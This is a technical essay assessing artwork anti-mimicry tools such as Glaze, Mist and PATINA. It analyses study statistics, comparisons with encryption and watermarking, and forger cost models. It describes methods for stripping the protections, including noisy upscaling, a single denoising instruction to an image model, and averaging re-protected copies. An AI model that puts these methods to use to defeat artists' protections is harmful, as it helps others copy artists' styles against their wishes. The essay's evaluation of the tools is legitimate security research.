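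Scores can also disagree widely. When PATINA's settings were chosen to pass an image-quality test, 96% of artworks passed that test but only 56% passed on CSD. Reporting only the score a tool was tuned for can therefore make the tool look much better than it is. For now, automated scores are most useful for comparing many settings of one tool, with people checking a sample of the results.

### How precise is the Hönig study?

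For one artist, one tool and one attack, each question has 50 answers, from five raters on each of ten prompts. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/50)

The standard error is about 7 percentage points for rates between 40% and 50%, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way. The uncertainty is larger than this because five people looking at the same two images tend to agree. If their answers have a modest correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 10 points. If they always agreed, there would be only ten independent observations, and the standard error would be 16 points.

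Many of the differences between individual artists may be noise. For noisy upscaling against Glaze, the ten artists' rates on quality range from 12% to 56%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. That is about twice what sampling error alone would produce, so some artists really were better protected than others. On style, the standard deviation is only 9 points, and chance could account for most or all of it.

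The averages are more reliable. If the ten artists were a random sample, the 95% range for noisy upscaling against Glaze would be about 29% to 49% on quality and 35% to 48% on style. Both ranges are just below 50%, so raters still had some preference for the images made from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues write that their best methods produce images that are on average indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art, which slightly overstates the result for any single attack on Glaze. For Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the ranges include 50%, so the data are compatible with a perfect attack but don't establish one.

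### The 10% ceiling

Hönig and colleagues also used the Glaze team's survey to work out how a forger who does nothing to get around Glaze should have scored in their own study. The survey implies that about 6% of imitations from protected art succeeded and about 4% of imitations from unprotected art failed. A rater should prefer the image from protected art only if that image succeeds or the other one fails. The probability that at least one of these happens cannot exceed the sum of the two:

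P(rater prefers the protected-art image) ≤ 6% + 4% = 10%

The observed rates, 22% on quality and 31% on style, were well above this.

The logic is sound if both groups of judges have the same standards, but there is good reason to doubt that they do. In a separate check, Hönig and colleagues asked paid raters whether their imitations of unprotected art were successful, and the raters said yes in just over 70% of cases. The failure rate was therefore nearly 30%, compared with 4% in the Glaze survey of artists. Replacing 4% with 30% raises the ceiling to 36%, which is above both observed rates.

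The gap between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that a different fine-tuning script undermined Glaze. The researchers' direct comparison is more convincing. They trained models on the same Glaze-protected pictures with the Glaze team's script and with their own, and their own script produced clearly better imitations, though they show this for only one artist.

### Picking the best of four

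A forger can try several attacks and keep the best picture, so for each prompt Hönig and colleagues took whichever of their four methods human evaluators judged most successful. They compared its image with a single image made from unprotected art. The "best-of-4" image received 57% to 62% of the votes on quality, depending on the tool, and 51% to 53% on style.

If each of the four attacks merely equalled the baseline, every prompt would have five equally good images, and the baseline would be the best of them one time in five. With ideal ranking, the best of the four attacks would therefore beat the baseline 80% of the time, so a score above 50% doesn't show complete success. The observed rates are far below 80%, which fits the earlier finding that each attack alone does somewhat worse than the baseline.

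Luck may also have raised the scores. If the votes that picked each winner also counted towards its score, random votes would produce scores of 66% to 72%, depending on whether the winner was chosen on both questions or on one. A fair test would have one group of raters pick the images and another score them. A test of how much damage the protection does should give the baseline four attempts too.

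The result still helps show what a forger can achieve, because real forgers do pick their best output and don't have to match the best of several imitations made from unprotected art. Someone who tries four methods and judges the results reasonably well can get an image that viewers like about as much as an ordinary imitation of unprotected art.

Shan and colleagues had tested this kind of persistence in their original paper. Their forger made 100 images from each prompt, without purification, and used CLIP to look for ones in the artist's genre. CLIP found at least one only 4.3% of the time, and more than 94% of the artists who rated these images said that the protection had still worked. The test shows that random variation seldom defeats Glaze when CLIP chooses the images. But CLIP is a poor substitute for a forger's own judgment, and the test doesn't cover a forger who purifies the pictures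 first and then chooses by eye.

### The average or the worst case?

In the cipher game, the attacker chooses the messages, so a cipher that protects most messages but leaks a few fails the test. Average scores are a much less strict test of protection tools, because a tool can score well while failing some artists. Hönig and colleagues argue that a tool should work for every artist, since a forger may only be interested in one.

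The worst result in a small study is a bad estimate of the real worst case. If ten artists all had a true rate of 42%, sampling error alone would usually push the highest observed rate above 50%. A better approach is to test many artworks, repeat each test, and report how many artworks fall below a stated minimum.

In their November 2026 study of 300 artworks and six protection methods, Kang and colleagues had each fine-tuned model draw a house, a tree, a woman, a city and a boat. They ran the training three times for 100 of the artworks and calculated their failure rates from those runs. The table shows the rates when they protected every artwork with the same method at the same strength.

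| Share of artworks below the 50% threshold | All 100 | Hardest 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Style similarity (CSD) | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Style similarity (ArtSim, a network trained to recognise artists and periods) | 18.4% | 49.1% |
| Image quality | 10.1% | 22.4% |

The hardest quarter consists of the artworks that turned out to need the strongest protection, so its high failure rate partly reflects how they were selected. The 48.4% for CSD also has a standard error of about 10 points because it comes from only 25 artworks. The useful finding is that about two thirds of the failures fall in that quarter, while the failure rate among the other 75 artworks is only about 8%. The overall average therefore understates the risk for the hardest quarter and overstates it for the rest.

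Protection scores differed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated runs on the same artwork, so training noise alone doesn't explain the variation. Comparing artworks with equally visible perturbations reduced the spread by only 10% to 19%, so visibility isn't the main cause either. Two artworks with similar textures and equally visible changes scored 0.95 and 0.02 under the same method.

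Artworks with detailed textures were harder to protect. Modern digital art and flat designs were apparently harder to protect too, for reasons that texture doesn't explain. Artists can't avoid this variation by posting more work. When Kang and colleagues trained models on portfolios of four or five pictures, protection varied about as much between portfolios as between single artworks.

Hönig and colleagues suggested that some artists look well protected because models copy their styles badly even without protection. Kang and colleagues found no consistent link between the two, but their formula already divides by how much of the style the model learned from the original artwork. Their result therefore shows that apparent protection has other causes, but not how much poor copying contributed to it in the earlier study.

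Strong purification made protection much less effective. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at the highest strength, 18/255, kept only 54% of artworks above the threshold on CSD. That strength is more than twice what Hönig and colleagues used for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. PATINA flagged 48% of the artworks as ones that no setting would protect well enough. The flag is informative, but 33% of the flagged artworks passed anyway, and 26% of the unflagged ones failed. These runs covered three protection methods, which did not include Glaze or Mist.

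### Protection through a series of edits

Pictures also change as people crop, compress, edit and repost them. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), a test procedure published in October, follows protected images through chains of four edits. Some chains use only AI edits that change a picture's content, attributes, style or layout. Others mix these with ordinary operations such as blurring and JPEG compression. The tests cover artworks, faces and objects, with four perturbation methods, including Mist, and four kinds of watermark, which hide a message in the picture. *PREEMPT* treats deliberate purification as a separate question.

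Watermarks are easy to score because the hidden bits are either right or wrong. After one AI edit, the four watermarks still gave 82% to 97% of their bits correctly on average. For perturbations, Tang and Bharati measure S(d), the similarity to the original after d edits, and divide it by the value before editing:

survival ratio = S(d) / S(0)

A fall in this ratio doesn't show that protection is wearing off, although the paper describes it that way. These perturbations are meant to spoil the edited image, so low similarity can mean that the protection is working. It can also mean that the edits did what the user asked. Even unprotected pictures fell to a similarity of about 0.49 after four AI edits of one type.

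Their control is more useful. They put unprotected pictures through the same edits and subtract:

Δ(d) = S(d) for the unprotected picture − S(d) for the protected picture

After one AI edit, average similarity was 0.73 for unprotected pictures, 0.47 for pictures protected with Mist and 0.27 for pictures protected with AdvDM, a method that raises the denoiser's error. Similarity remained higher for unprotected pictures through longer chains of edits, so the perturbations still had some effect after several edits.

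Tang and Bharati also report that a method's rank after one edit poorly predicts its rank after four, and that one-edit scores explain only about 16% of the variation in survival over a whole chain. They rank Mist among the strongest methods after one edit, yet by their own similarity scores it disrupted that edit the least of the four. Toolmakers would benefit from copying the matched control and the repeated edits, but this ranking is weak evidence of which tool protects best. Like the other editing tests, these experiments provide only indirect evidence about style mimicry.

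## Which parts of the comparison with encryption hold?

A protected picture posted online is like an encrypted message in that once an opponent has a copy, nobody can take it back or strengthen its protection. But a cipher relies on a secret key, and its users can make it vastly harder to break with almost no extra effort. Style-protection tools have neither advantage, so their makers can't expect to match cryptographers' results, even if they test their work as severely.

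### The missing key

Encryption works because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. The reader uses the key to recover the message exactly, while anyone without it sees what looks like random noise. An artist could encrypt a file for a single client in this way, but an online portfolio must show the pictures properly to every stranger who visits, including the forger.

The style remains visible in a protected picture, so a skilled painter could study it and copy it by hand. The tool is only designed to make a certain kind of software misinterpret the picture, and nothing prevents someone from building software that processes pictures more as people do.

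Glaze's makers suggest that something does stay hidden from attackers. On the University of Chicago page about the tool, they compare its effect to an extra dimension of the art, visible to AI models but not to people. They write that an attacker who doesn't know exactly which dimension this is will struggle to disrupt it, and that "it changes and is different on each art piece". If that were right, the dimension would work rather like a key.

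Part of this variation is random. In the version that Shan and colleagues describe, the program draws its target style from the quarter of 1,119 candidates that are at a suitable distance from the artist's own style. That gives about 280 possibilities, about as many as an eight-bit key. The rest comes mostly from the artwork, which the forger can see.

A forger can succeed without finding the target style, so the small number of styles is not the main problem. An attacker who lacks the key to a good cipher recovers nothing, but noisy upscaling, the best attack that Hönig and colleagues tested, defeated much of Glaze's protection without identifying the target style or the direction of the perturbation.

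In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues studied tools that protect photographs of faces. They considered a hypothetical tool that uses a different secret random value for each user. This value might work more like an encryption key, because an attacker who learned to undo one person's perturbations would still fail against another's. Existing tools did not work this way, and the researchers called designing one that did an open problem. Such a tool might resist programs like LightShed, which learn a tool's traces from examples, but it would not help against a future model that the perturbations fail to fool.

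Research on watermarks shows that a key helps little when the attacker only wants to destroy something. A watermark can have an intended reader, since the company that generated an image can keep a key and use it to check for the mark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) describes an attack on a recent watermark of this kind, built on a cryptographic code. The attacker crops and resizes the image, which looks the same afterward, but about half the bits in its latent representation change. If each bit flips with a probability of one half, the result carries no information about the original bits, so no detector can recover the mark. The key may stop other people from reading or faking the mark, but they can erase it without the key, and purification also works by erasing.

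### Perturbation budget instead of key length

AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Encryption with the longer key therefore takes about 40% more work, but the number of keys an attacker would have to try grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸. This lets cryptographers leave a huge margin for faster computers and somewhat better attacks.

The nearest equivalent for an artist is a larger perturbation budget, which alters the picture more visibly. Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and protected pictures and asked whether they would post the protected version on their own websites. At Glaze's standard budget of 0.05, more than 92% were willing. At 0.2, where the changes are obvious, only about a third were. Even that figure is surprisingly high, though more than 80% of artists said they already used cruder protection, such as visible watermarks or low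 resolution.

The larger budget helped artists little. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the share who rated the protection successful from 93.3% to 96.1%. But the ratings were already close to the maximum, and they concern a forger who doesn't purify the pictures. Kang and colleagues' tests of other methods are more informative about forgers who do. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at its highest strength still left nearly half the artworks below the minimum level of protection.

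A rough calculation shows why a stronger perturbation doesn't work like a longer key. Suppose the forger adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. How well the best possible test could then detect a known perturbation δ depends only on the ratio

‖δ‖ / σ

If the tool doubles the perturbation, the forger can restore the old ratio of noise to perturbation by doubling the noise, which takes no extra computing time. But the extra noise destroys more of the picture's detail, as the Glaze team pointed out in its reply to Hönig and colleagues on the University of Chicago site. A larger perturbation can therefore make the forger's training pictures worse, but it also makes the artist's posted pictures worse, and neither effect grows exponentially.

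An attacker trying to break a cipher also can't tell when a guess is close, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same kind of gibberish as any other wrong key. A forger who removes most of a perturbation can see the imitations improve and adjust the method. Shan and colleagues argue that art has a threshold too, because even a small shift in style can spoil an imitation. If that threshold were very strict, weakened perturbations would still ruin almost every picture, but the success rates after noisy upscaling suggest that they don't.

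### Secrecy as a way to gain time

Shan and colleagues, who made Glaze, say they kept the program closed source "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy learns the design. They accepted that standard in their original tests, which assumed that the forger knew the algorithm and the encoder it used. They also published the algorithm, but they keep the code, the exact settings and the details of later changes secret.

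Attackers can do a lot without those details, because anyone can run the program on their own pictures, as Hönig and colleagues did. Training a removal program requires pairs of original and protected pictures. At 1.2 minutes per picture, the speed Shan and colleagues reported for a good graphics card, making a thousand pairs takes 20 hours.

There is little evidence that closed code made Glaze much safer than its rivals. Hönig and colleagues had the code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but noisy upscaling worked only slightly better against those two than against Glaze. Differences in design or in the strength of the perturbations could easily explain such a small gap. Secrecy also did not clearly delay a successful attack on Glaze, since all three tools came out at about the same time and the same paper reported successful attacks on all of them.

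As Hall and colleagues accept, there is still a reasonable case for using secrecy to delay attackers. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's observation that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly. Few research groups test style-protection tools, so Glaze would probably gain less from openness than AES did. Its makers can also change hidden settings in each release, and a removal program trained on the old version may then work badly until someone retrains it. A few months of protection could matter to an artist who is losing commissions now.

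The case would be stronger if the program ran only on its makers' servers. They offer such a service, WebGlaze, by invitation to artists who don't use generative AI. Its operators could limit how many pictures each person processes and investigate anyone who uploads thousands. But an attacker can download the desktop version, which works offline so that artists don't have to send their art to anyone. The makers therefore can't monitor or limit how people use that version.

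Secrecy also delays the people who would warn artists. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. A forger who finds a flaw has no reason to announce it, and meanwhile artists keep posting pictures that they can't take back. Closed code therefore helps artists only if it slows forgers more than it slows outside testers. It does nothing against cleaning methods that work without any knowledge of the tool.

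### Facial recognition and the problem of moving first

The best study of what happens when the protecting side has to act first is about facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes, an earlier tool from the Chicago group, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, and LowKey, a similar tool. Both alter photographs before their owners post them, to mislead companies that scrape the web for labelled photographs and use them to identify people.

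A typical facial-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, and stores the list with the person's name. It identifies a new face by finding the stored photograph with the closest features. Fawkes and LowKey shift the features of posted photographs away from the person's real ones. An unprotected picture taken later, perhaps by a security camera, should then match somebody else.

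Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game played in rounds. In each round the user perturbs and posts new photographs, and the company may train on everything it has collected. Both can change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change a photograph that the company already has. If the company discovers a training method in round 10 that defeats the perturbations from the first five rounds, it can train on only the photographs from those rounds. A perturbation therefore has to work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, and a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still reliably recognise them at 30.

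The researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they protected all the photographs that the company would collect and measured how often the system misidentified the person's other photographs. The tools worked well against an ordinary system, raising the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

The researchers then trained a facial recognition system to resist the tools. They ran photographs of up to 265 other people through Fawkes and LowKey, and taught the system to give the original and perturbed versions the same name. They only had to run the tools, not read their code. The system then recognised protected people as easily as everyone else. This training is much easier than making a classifier withstand adversarial examples, because an attacker can look for a new perturbation after the classifier is trained, whereas photographs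 already online keep the perturbations they were posted with.

A company can also look for protected photographs and discard them if it has others. The researchers trained a detector with examples from only 25 people. It found 99.8% of other people's protected photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were protected. Stronger perturbations were slightly easier to detect, with accuracy rising from 99.1% at the lowest of Fawkes's three settings to 99.8% at the highest.

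Finally, the researchers considered a company that knows nothing about the tools and waits for better models. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the surrogate model that its makers had used to compute the perturbations. Version 1.0, from April 2021, always fooled its own surrogate model and worked against several older models, but it failed against the newer MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but did badly against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to recognise faces.

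These face results are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest that waiting for newer models defeats the tools. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so Fawkes was already out of date when it was released. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and a company would have had to adapt it to faces, as the researchers did. The adapted model still misidentified 16% of the photographs of people who used LowKey, about twice its usual error rate.

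A separate experiment on pictures of ordinary objects gives clearer evidence about the effect of time. The researchers computed perturbations that fooled four image classifiers available in 2015. Those models had the right answer among their top five guesses for 93% of the original pictures and none of the perturbed ones. The table shows how two other models did on the same perturbed pictures.

| Model | Top five, normal pictures | Top five, perturbed pictures | First guess, normal pictures | First guess, perturbed pictures |
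|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, December 2015 | 93% | 36% | 76% | 8% |
| ViT-16, October 2020 | 97% | 86% | 83% | 57% |

Five years of progress had removed most of the perturbations' effect, but they still lowered the accuracy of the newer model's first guess by 26 percentage points.

### Do the results for faces apply to art?

Shan and colleagues argue that art is easier to protect than faces. A recognition system has to output a name, and a weakened perturbation that slightly lowers its confidence usually leaves that name unchanged, but an image generator's output varies continuously, so a weakened perturbation can still leave a visible flaw. They trained a base model to resist Glaze, using the method Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had applied to faces. This made the perturbations somewhat less effective, but it also made the generated pictures worse, and most artists still rated the protection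 successful.

Because the two problems differ in this way, the results for faces don't prove that Glaze fails. But the test covers only one way of adapting to the tool. Purification changes the training pictures rather than the forger's model, so it avoids the damage that Shan and colleagues observed.

Artists also face a different opponent, which leaves them worse off. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) explain that most such tools are designed for use against a large system that isn't looking for anyone in particular, and will probably fail if someone makes a targeted effort to identify a person, for instance by hiring a private investigator. A forger has usually chosen the artist in advance and can inspect every imitation, try another cleaning method and search for older copies of the artist's work.

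Lasting protection may matter less for art than for faces, because people can change their style more easily than their face. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles. For this less worried group, a picture posted today may need protection for only a few years. An illustrator with a stable, recognisable style needs it for much longer.

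### Stored ciphertext and re-uploaded art

Cryptographers face a similar problem when someone records encrypted messages now and hopes to decrypt them later with a quantum computer. Switching to a better cipher protects future messages but does nothing for the recorded ones. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps organisations decide when to switch. Suppose information must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher will take y years, and someone will be able to break the old cipher in z years. The organisation is in trouble if

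x + y > z

The same rule applies to artists if x is the number of years they want their style to be hard to copy. A cipher's designers can try to make z very large by choosing a long key, but toolmakers have no comparable method. Hönig and colleagues published their attack 15 months after Glaze's release, but the methods they used were older than the tool, so z was zero for a forger who thought of combining them.

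The Glaze team expects artists to update their tools and "re-glaze their images as needed". Re-glazing helps against a forger who starts collecting after the artist has replaced every picture and who looks only at the artist's own pages. It can't change copies that people have already downloaded or reposted, or copies in web archives.

New work gradually makes up a larger share of an artist's portfolio. If an artist has M unprotected pictures online and adds Y protected ones each year, the protected share after t years is

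tY / (M + tY)

Shan and colleagues found that, among artists who already had work online, more than 40% were adding over a quarter of that original number of pieces each year. An artist who adds exactly a quarter each year, and protects every new piece, will have a fifth of their portfolio protected after one year and half after four. But a forger needs only about 20 pictures and can often see when the artist posted them, so they can pick older, unprotected ones.

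The Fawkes study directly tested switching to a better version. When the researchers protected all of a person's photographs with the new version, 1.0, its surrogate model misidentified the person every time. When they protected half with the old version and half with the new one, the error rate was 6%. One unprotected photograph among protected ones also defeated the tools they tested. The effect on art is probably less abrupt, because a recognition system needs only one good match, whereas a forger's model learns from a whole set of pictures. But a forger who can tell which version protects each picture can leave out those protected with the new one.

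Re-uploading can even give the forger something to work with. If they have two versions of one picture, with perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, they can average them:

½(x + δ₁) + ½(x + δ₂) = x + ½(δ₁ + δ₂)

If a forger averages two protected copies of a picture, and their perturbations are unrelated and equally strong, the remaining perturbation is about 71% as strong as either. If both perturbations push the picture towards the same target style, averaging may weaken them very little. And if the unprotected original was ever online, the forger may not need to average anything. Re-protection therefore helps most when artists are just starting out or have changed their style, because forgers have few useful old pictures of theirs.

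### The SDMI challenge

Copy protection for music is a closer precedent than encryption. It tries to stop customers from copying songs they are allowed to play, just as tools that protect artists try to stop forgers from mimicking the style of pictures they are allowed to look at. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six of its technologies. Four were watermarks, faint signals that listeners shouldn't notice but a music player could detect and use to reject unauthorised files.

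*Reading Between the Lines* describes SDMI's contest to remove watermarks from songs, which Craver, McGregor and colleagues entered. For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second song that was also marked. Contestants had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and an online checker reported whether they had succeeded. They had about three weeks and no description of how the marks worked.

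The team, from Princeton and Rice universities, got past the checker on all four. For one watermark, they cut the music into short frames and calculated the strength and phase of each frequency. Write X for a frame of the unmarked song, Y for the same frame with the mark, and Z for a frame of the second song. They estimated the effect of the mark and divided it out:

H = Y / X, cleaned frame = Z / H

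This took almost no understanding of the watermark. Further analysis suggested that the watermark consisted of faint echoes, and the team then found a patent describing a very similar scheme. Using the patent, they worked out a repeating pattern of delays, which seemed to be the watermark's secret key.

Another mark added bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz, and filtering out that band removed the mark. They disrupted a third by stretching and squeezing the timing of the music by at most 0.6 milliseconds, a distortion they had developed while studying a different watermark. This attack is the most like noisy upscaling, because it worked without locating the mark.

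In the blog post *How Watermarks Fail* (Freedom to Tinker, 2006), Edward Felten, a member of the team, calls the comparison of marked and unmarked copies a "Rosetta Stone" attack. SDMI gave contestants one pair of copies for each watermark, while anyone with Glaze can make thousands of pairs. Felten thinks secrecy works best when a company releases only one version of each file, tells nobody where the mark is, and keeps the detector to itself. A company could use such a mark to recognise its own recordings on the radio. Glaze has no public detector, but the program that adds the perturbation is public.

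Glaze's makers reject the comparison with watermarks because Glaze doesn't hide a message. They are right that the mechanism is different, since a watermark fails when a detector can't find it and Glaze's perturbation fails when a model learns the style anyway. But both are faint signals that have to survive in a file an opponent can alter freely, and both have to be weak enough for the audience to accept.

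In both cases, it is also hard to decide what counts as a successful attack. SDMI contestants had to remove the mark and preserve the sound, and people disagreed about whether the attacks had damaged the music too much for expert listeners. The filtered version of one song passed SDMI's own listening test. Craver and colleagues were confident that they could refine the other attacks with more marked music to study.

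The rules made the challenge harder than real piracy. Contestants had less information than a pirate with a working player would have, and the checker ruled out an attack that such a pirate could have used. The successful attacks were therefore strong evidence that the watermarks were insecure, though three weeks without a successful attack would have been poor evidence that they were secure.

SDMI had offered a small payment to successful contestants who signed a confidentiality agreement. The team declined the offer so they could publish. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned them on 9 April 2001 that disclosing what they had learned could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. On 26 April, Felten (2001) told a research workshop in Pittsburgh that the team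 would not present its paper, which the reviewers had enthusiastically recommended.

The following month, SDMI suspended its work without agreeing on a technology to adopt. The team presented the paper in August at the USENIX Security conference, where Glaze's makers presented theirs 22 years later. IT World Canada reported that Felten called it only a partial victory, because the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper would probably keep trying.

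## What does an attack cost, and which attackers does that stop?

A cipher is meant to withstand anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, however much they hope to gain. A protection tool could help artists without meeting that standard. If it makes mimicry take slightly more money or effort than it is worth, a sensible forger will give up or choose another artist. It may therefore stop a casual hobbyist but not a business that has more to gain.

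### The forger's sums

Let V be what the imitation is worth to the forger, after subtracting the ordinary cost of fine-tuning. Mimicking a protected artist pays if

V − Q > D/N + m·c + L

Here Q is the value lost because the imitation is worse, D is the cost of developing an attack, and N is the number of times people use it. The forger cleans m pictures at a cost of c each. L is the expected legal cost, which is the chance of being held liable times the penalty.

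The value of a successful attack to the forger, V, depends on the forger's alternatives. Someone who wants a pleasant watercolour style, and doesn't care whose, loses almost nothing by switching to an unprotected artist, so a small obstacle is enough to deter them. Someone who wants to undercut a particular illustrator can't switch, so they have more reason to try to get past the protection.

These invented figures show how the calculation works. An imitation saves the forger a $200 commission, but cleaning lowers its value by $40, which leaves $160. A specialist charges $4,000 to develop the attack. The forger then cleans 20 pictures, each taking a minute on a graphics card rented at $1 an hour, which costs 33 cents in total. Legal risk is counted as zero for now. The last column shows an attack on a cipher that also costs $4,000 to develop but then needs $10,000 of computing for every key.

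| Times people use the attack | Development cost per use | Total per artist mimicked | Total per cipher key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000.33 | $14,000 |
| 100 | $40 | $40.33 | $10,040 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.73 | $10,000.40 |

A forger who pays for the whole attack loses heavily, but the attack becomes worthwhile once its cost is spread over 26 uses. Real forgers may pay less than the amounts in the table, because researchers develop attacks for their own reasons and give them away. Hönig and colleagues published their code, so anyone who downloads it pays nothing towards D.

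An attack can be shared like this because, as Martin and colleagues note, Glaze's perturbations contain patterns that recur across images. With a good cipher, finding one user's key doesn't help with finding anyone else's, although a mathematical break like the one that defeated SIKE makes every key easy to recover.

Developing a special attack may not be worth the effort when a better general-purpose model is available. Pleimling and colleagues tested attacks on UnGANable, a tool that protects portraits against deepfakes. They trained an image model, SDXL, on pairs of protected and unprotected portraits, which raised its success rate from 64% to 70%. Stable Diffusion 3, a better general-purpose model, reached 78% without that training.

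Computing time doesn't favour the artist either. Based on the times Shan and colleagues reported, protecting 20 pictures with Glaze takes about 24 minutes on a good graphics card, and fine-tuning a model on about 20 pictures takes 18 minutes on a cheap one. The forger also has to clean the pictures, but only once, as Zhao and colleagues found.

When an attack is shared, deterrence depends almost entirely on lost quality and legal risk. Forgers can often make up for lost quality by generating more images. At the minimum level of protection that Kang and colleagues used in most of their tests, about half the forger's images fail, so a forger needs two attempts on average for each usable image. They also tested a stricter level at which 80% fail, which raises the average to five. Generating five images still costs little, although somebody has to look through the results.

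This calculation assumes that each image has an independent chance of success, but if the model never learned the style, further attempts won't help. The stricter level is also hard to reach. Even with more visible changes than in the main comparison, using one method at one strength left 34.5% of artworks below that level on style similarity, and PATINA's tailored settings left 22.8% below it.

### A hobbyist with a standard script

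A hobbyist may not know that the pictures are protected, and so has to guess why the imitations come out badly. Getting around the protection mainly takes attention rather than money, and a casual user may have little to spare. Protection helps most clearly against these users, because raters usually preferred imitations of unprotected art when the forger did nothing to get around the tool.

A hobbyist who has heard of Glaze needs only one extra step, which is to instruct an image model to remove the noise. Pleimling and colleagues tried eight wordings of this instruction. On the protected portraits, success with Stable Diffusion 3 ranged from 63% to 78%, so the attack did not depend on finding the best wording. *One Prompt Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar attack on invisible watermarks, in which one instruction to a public image editor preserves what the picture shows but makes the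 hidden message unreliable.

Price matters more to someone who cleans thousands of pictures than to a hobbyist with 20, who can use a free model or pay for a few requests. Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o, a commercial model, on only a subset of their images because of its cost.

These experiments show what hobbyists could do, but not whether they would choose to do it. Hönig and colleagues expect forgers to persist because they already ignore artists' requests not to use their work. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who has singled out an artist, but a weaker one about casual users, because cleaning pictures takes a little more effort than ignoring a request.

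### A paid mimicry service

Some companies fine-tune models on pictures that customers upload. They can employ people who understand protection tools and spread the cost of an attack over all their customers. If protected pictures led to complaints and refunds, a company could clean every upload without checking which ones were protected.

The customer can also remove the perturbations without the company knowing. Hönig and colleagues point out that their best attack changes only the training pictures, so it works with any service that accepts uploads, even if the service keeps its model secret.

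A company may even remove protection by accident, at no extra cost. Zhao and colleagues include ordinary users and services in their threat model because routine processing with a different image model can weaken a perturbation that nobody was trying to remove.

The only evidence about a real service is the Glaze team's test on scenario.gg, whose processing evidently didn't defeat the tool. But the test covered one company more than three years ago, when Glaze was new and few customers could have complained about it.

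A company has more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist because it has money and a reputation, and artists can identify and sue it. A modest legal risk could therefore deter a company even if computing costs would not.

### A company that scrapes images at scale

A company training a base model usually has no interest in any particular artist, because one person's portfolio is a tiny part of hundreds of millions of images and is worth almost nothing to the company. The company's easiest response to a protected picture is to leave it out of the training data.

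Suppose a company has 500 million pictures and one in a thousand is protected. Cleaning all of them at one second each would take about 139,000 computing hours, or $139,000 at the rental price used earlier. Running a detector that takes a hundredth of a second per picture would cost about $1,400, and discarding the protected pictures it found would shrink the training set by at most 0.1%. These figures are also invented, but they show why filtering is attractive. LightShed's results on Nightshade images show that filtering is technically practical, though not that companies do it.

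Many artists would be glad to have their pictures filtered out of a training set, since they wanted the company to leave their work alone. A detector that is easy to run would make Nightshade a weaker deterrent to scraping, but treating pictures with Nightshade could still keep them out of the training set.

This doesn't help against a forger who fine-tunes the finished model on the same artist's pictures. It also doesn't help if reposted copies without the perturbation end up in the training set.

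### A user with a reference picture

Forgers increasingly don't need to fine-tune a model. Current image editors accept a picture with an instruction, so a user can upload an illustration and ask for a castle in the same style. The user may know nothing about protection, and if the perturbation has no effect on the editor, getting past it takes no extra effort or money.

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth aim to spoil what a model learns from pictures, but an editor that works from a reference picture doesn't change the model's weights. It divides the reference and the new picture into small patches, and a mechanism called attention determines how strongly each new patch draws on each reference patch. Several recent defences try to disrupt this process directly.

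*DeContext as Defense* (2025) weakens the link between the two pictures, so that the editor makes less use of the reference. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, instead spread the attention out, so that the editor can't pick out the details it needs. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i in one picture gives to patch j in the other, their method searches for a perturbation that raises the entropy

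H = −Σ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

in both directions. Entropy is higher when the weight is spread over many patches. The method doesn't need to know what instruction the user will give.

Grebe and colleagues tested it on two editors that anyone can download, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. Some tasks changed an existing scene, and others moved a person or object into a new one. An edit failed if it ignored the instruction, lost the subject's identity or came out visibly damaged. The table shows the share of edits that human raters judged successful, with 150 tasks in each column.

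| Protection | FLUX.2, new scene | FLUX.2, same scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| PhotoGuard: pull the encoder's output towards an uninformative target | 7.3% | 11.3% | 59.3% |
| EditShield: push the encoder's output away from the original | 6.0% | 13.3% | 38.0% |
| DeContext: reduce attention to the reference | 50.7% | 38.0% | 20.0% |
| VETO: spread attention out | 7.3% | 0.7% | 12.7% |

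On FLUX.2, VETO used a perturbation budget of 4/255, while the others used between 8/255 and 32/255. So perturbations can work against current editors, sometimes with very small changes. PhotoGuard's result is especially relevant to art because one mode of Mist uses much the same idea. PhotoGuard worked well on FLUX.2 and poorly on FIBO-Edit, even though the researchers computed its perturbations against each editor's own encoder.

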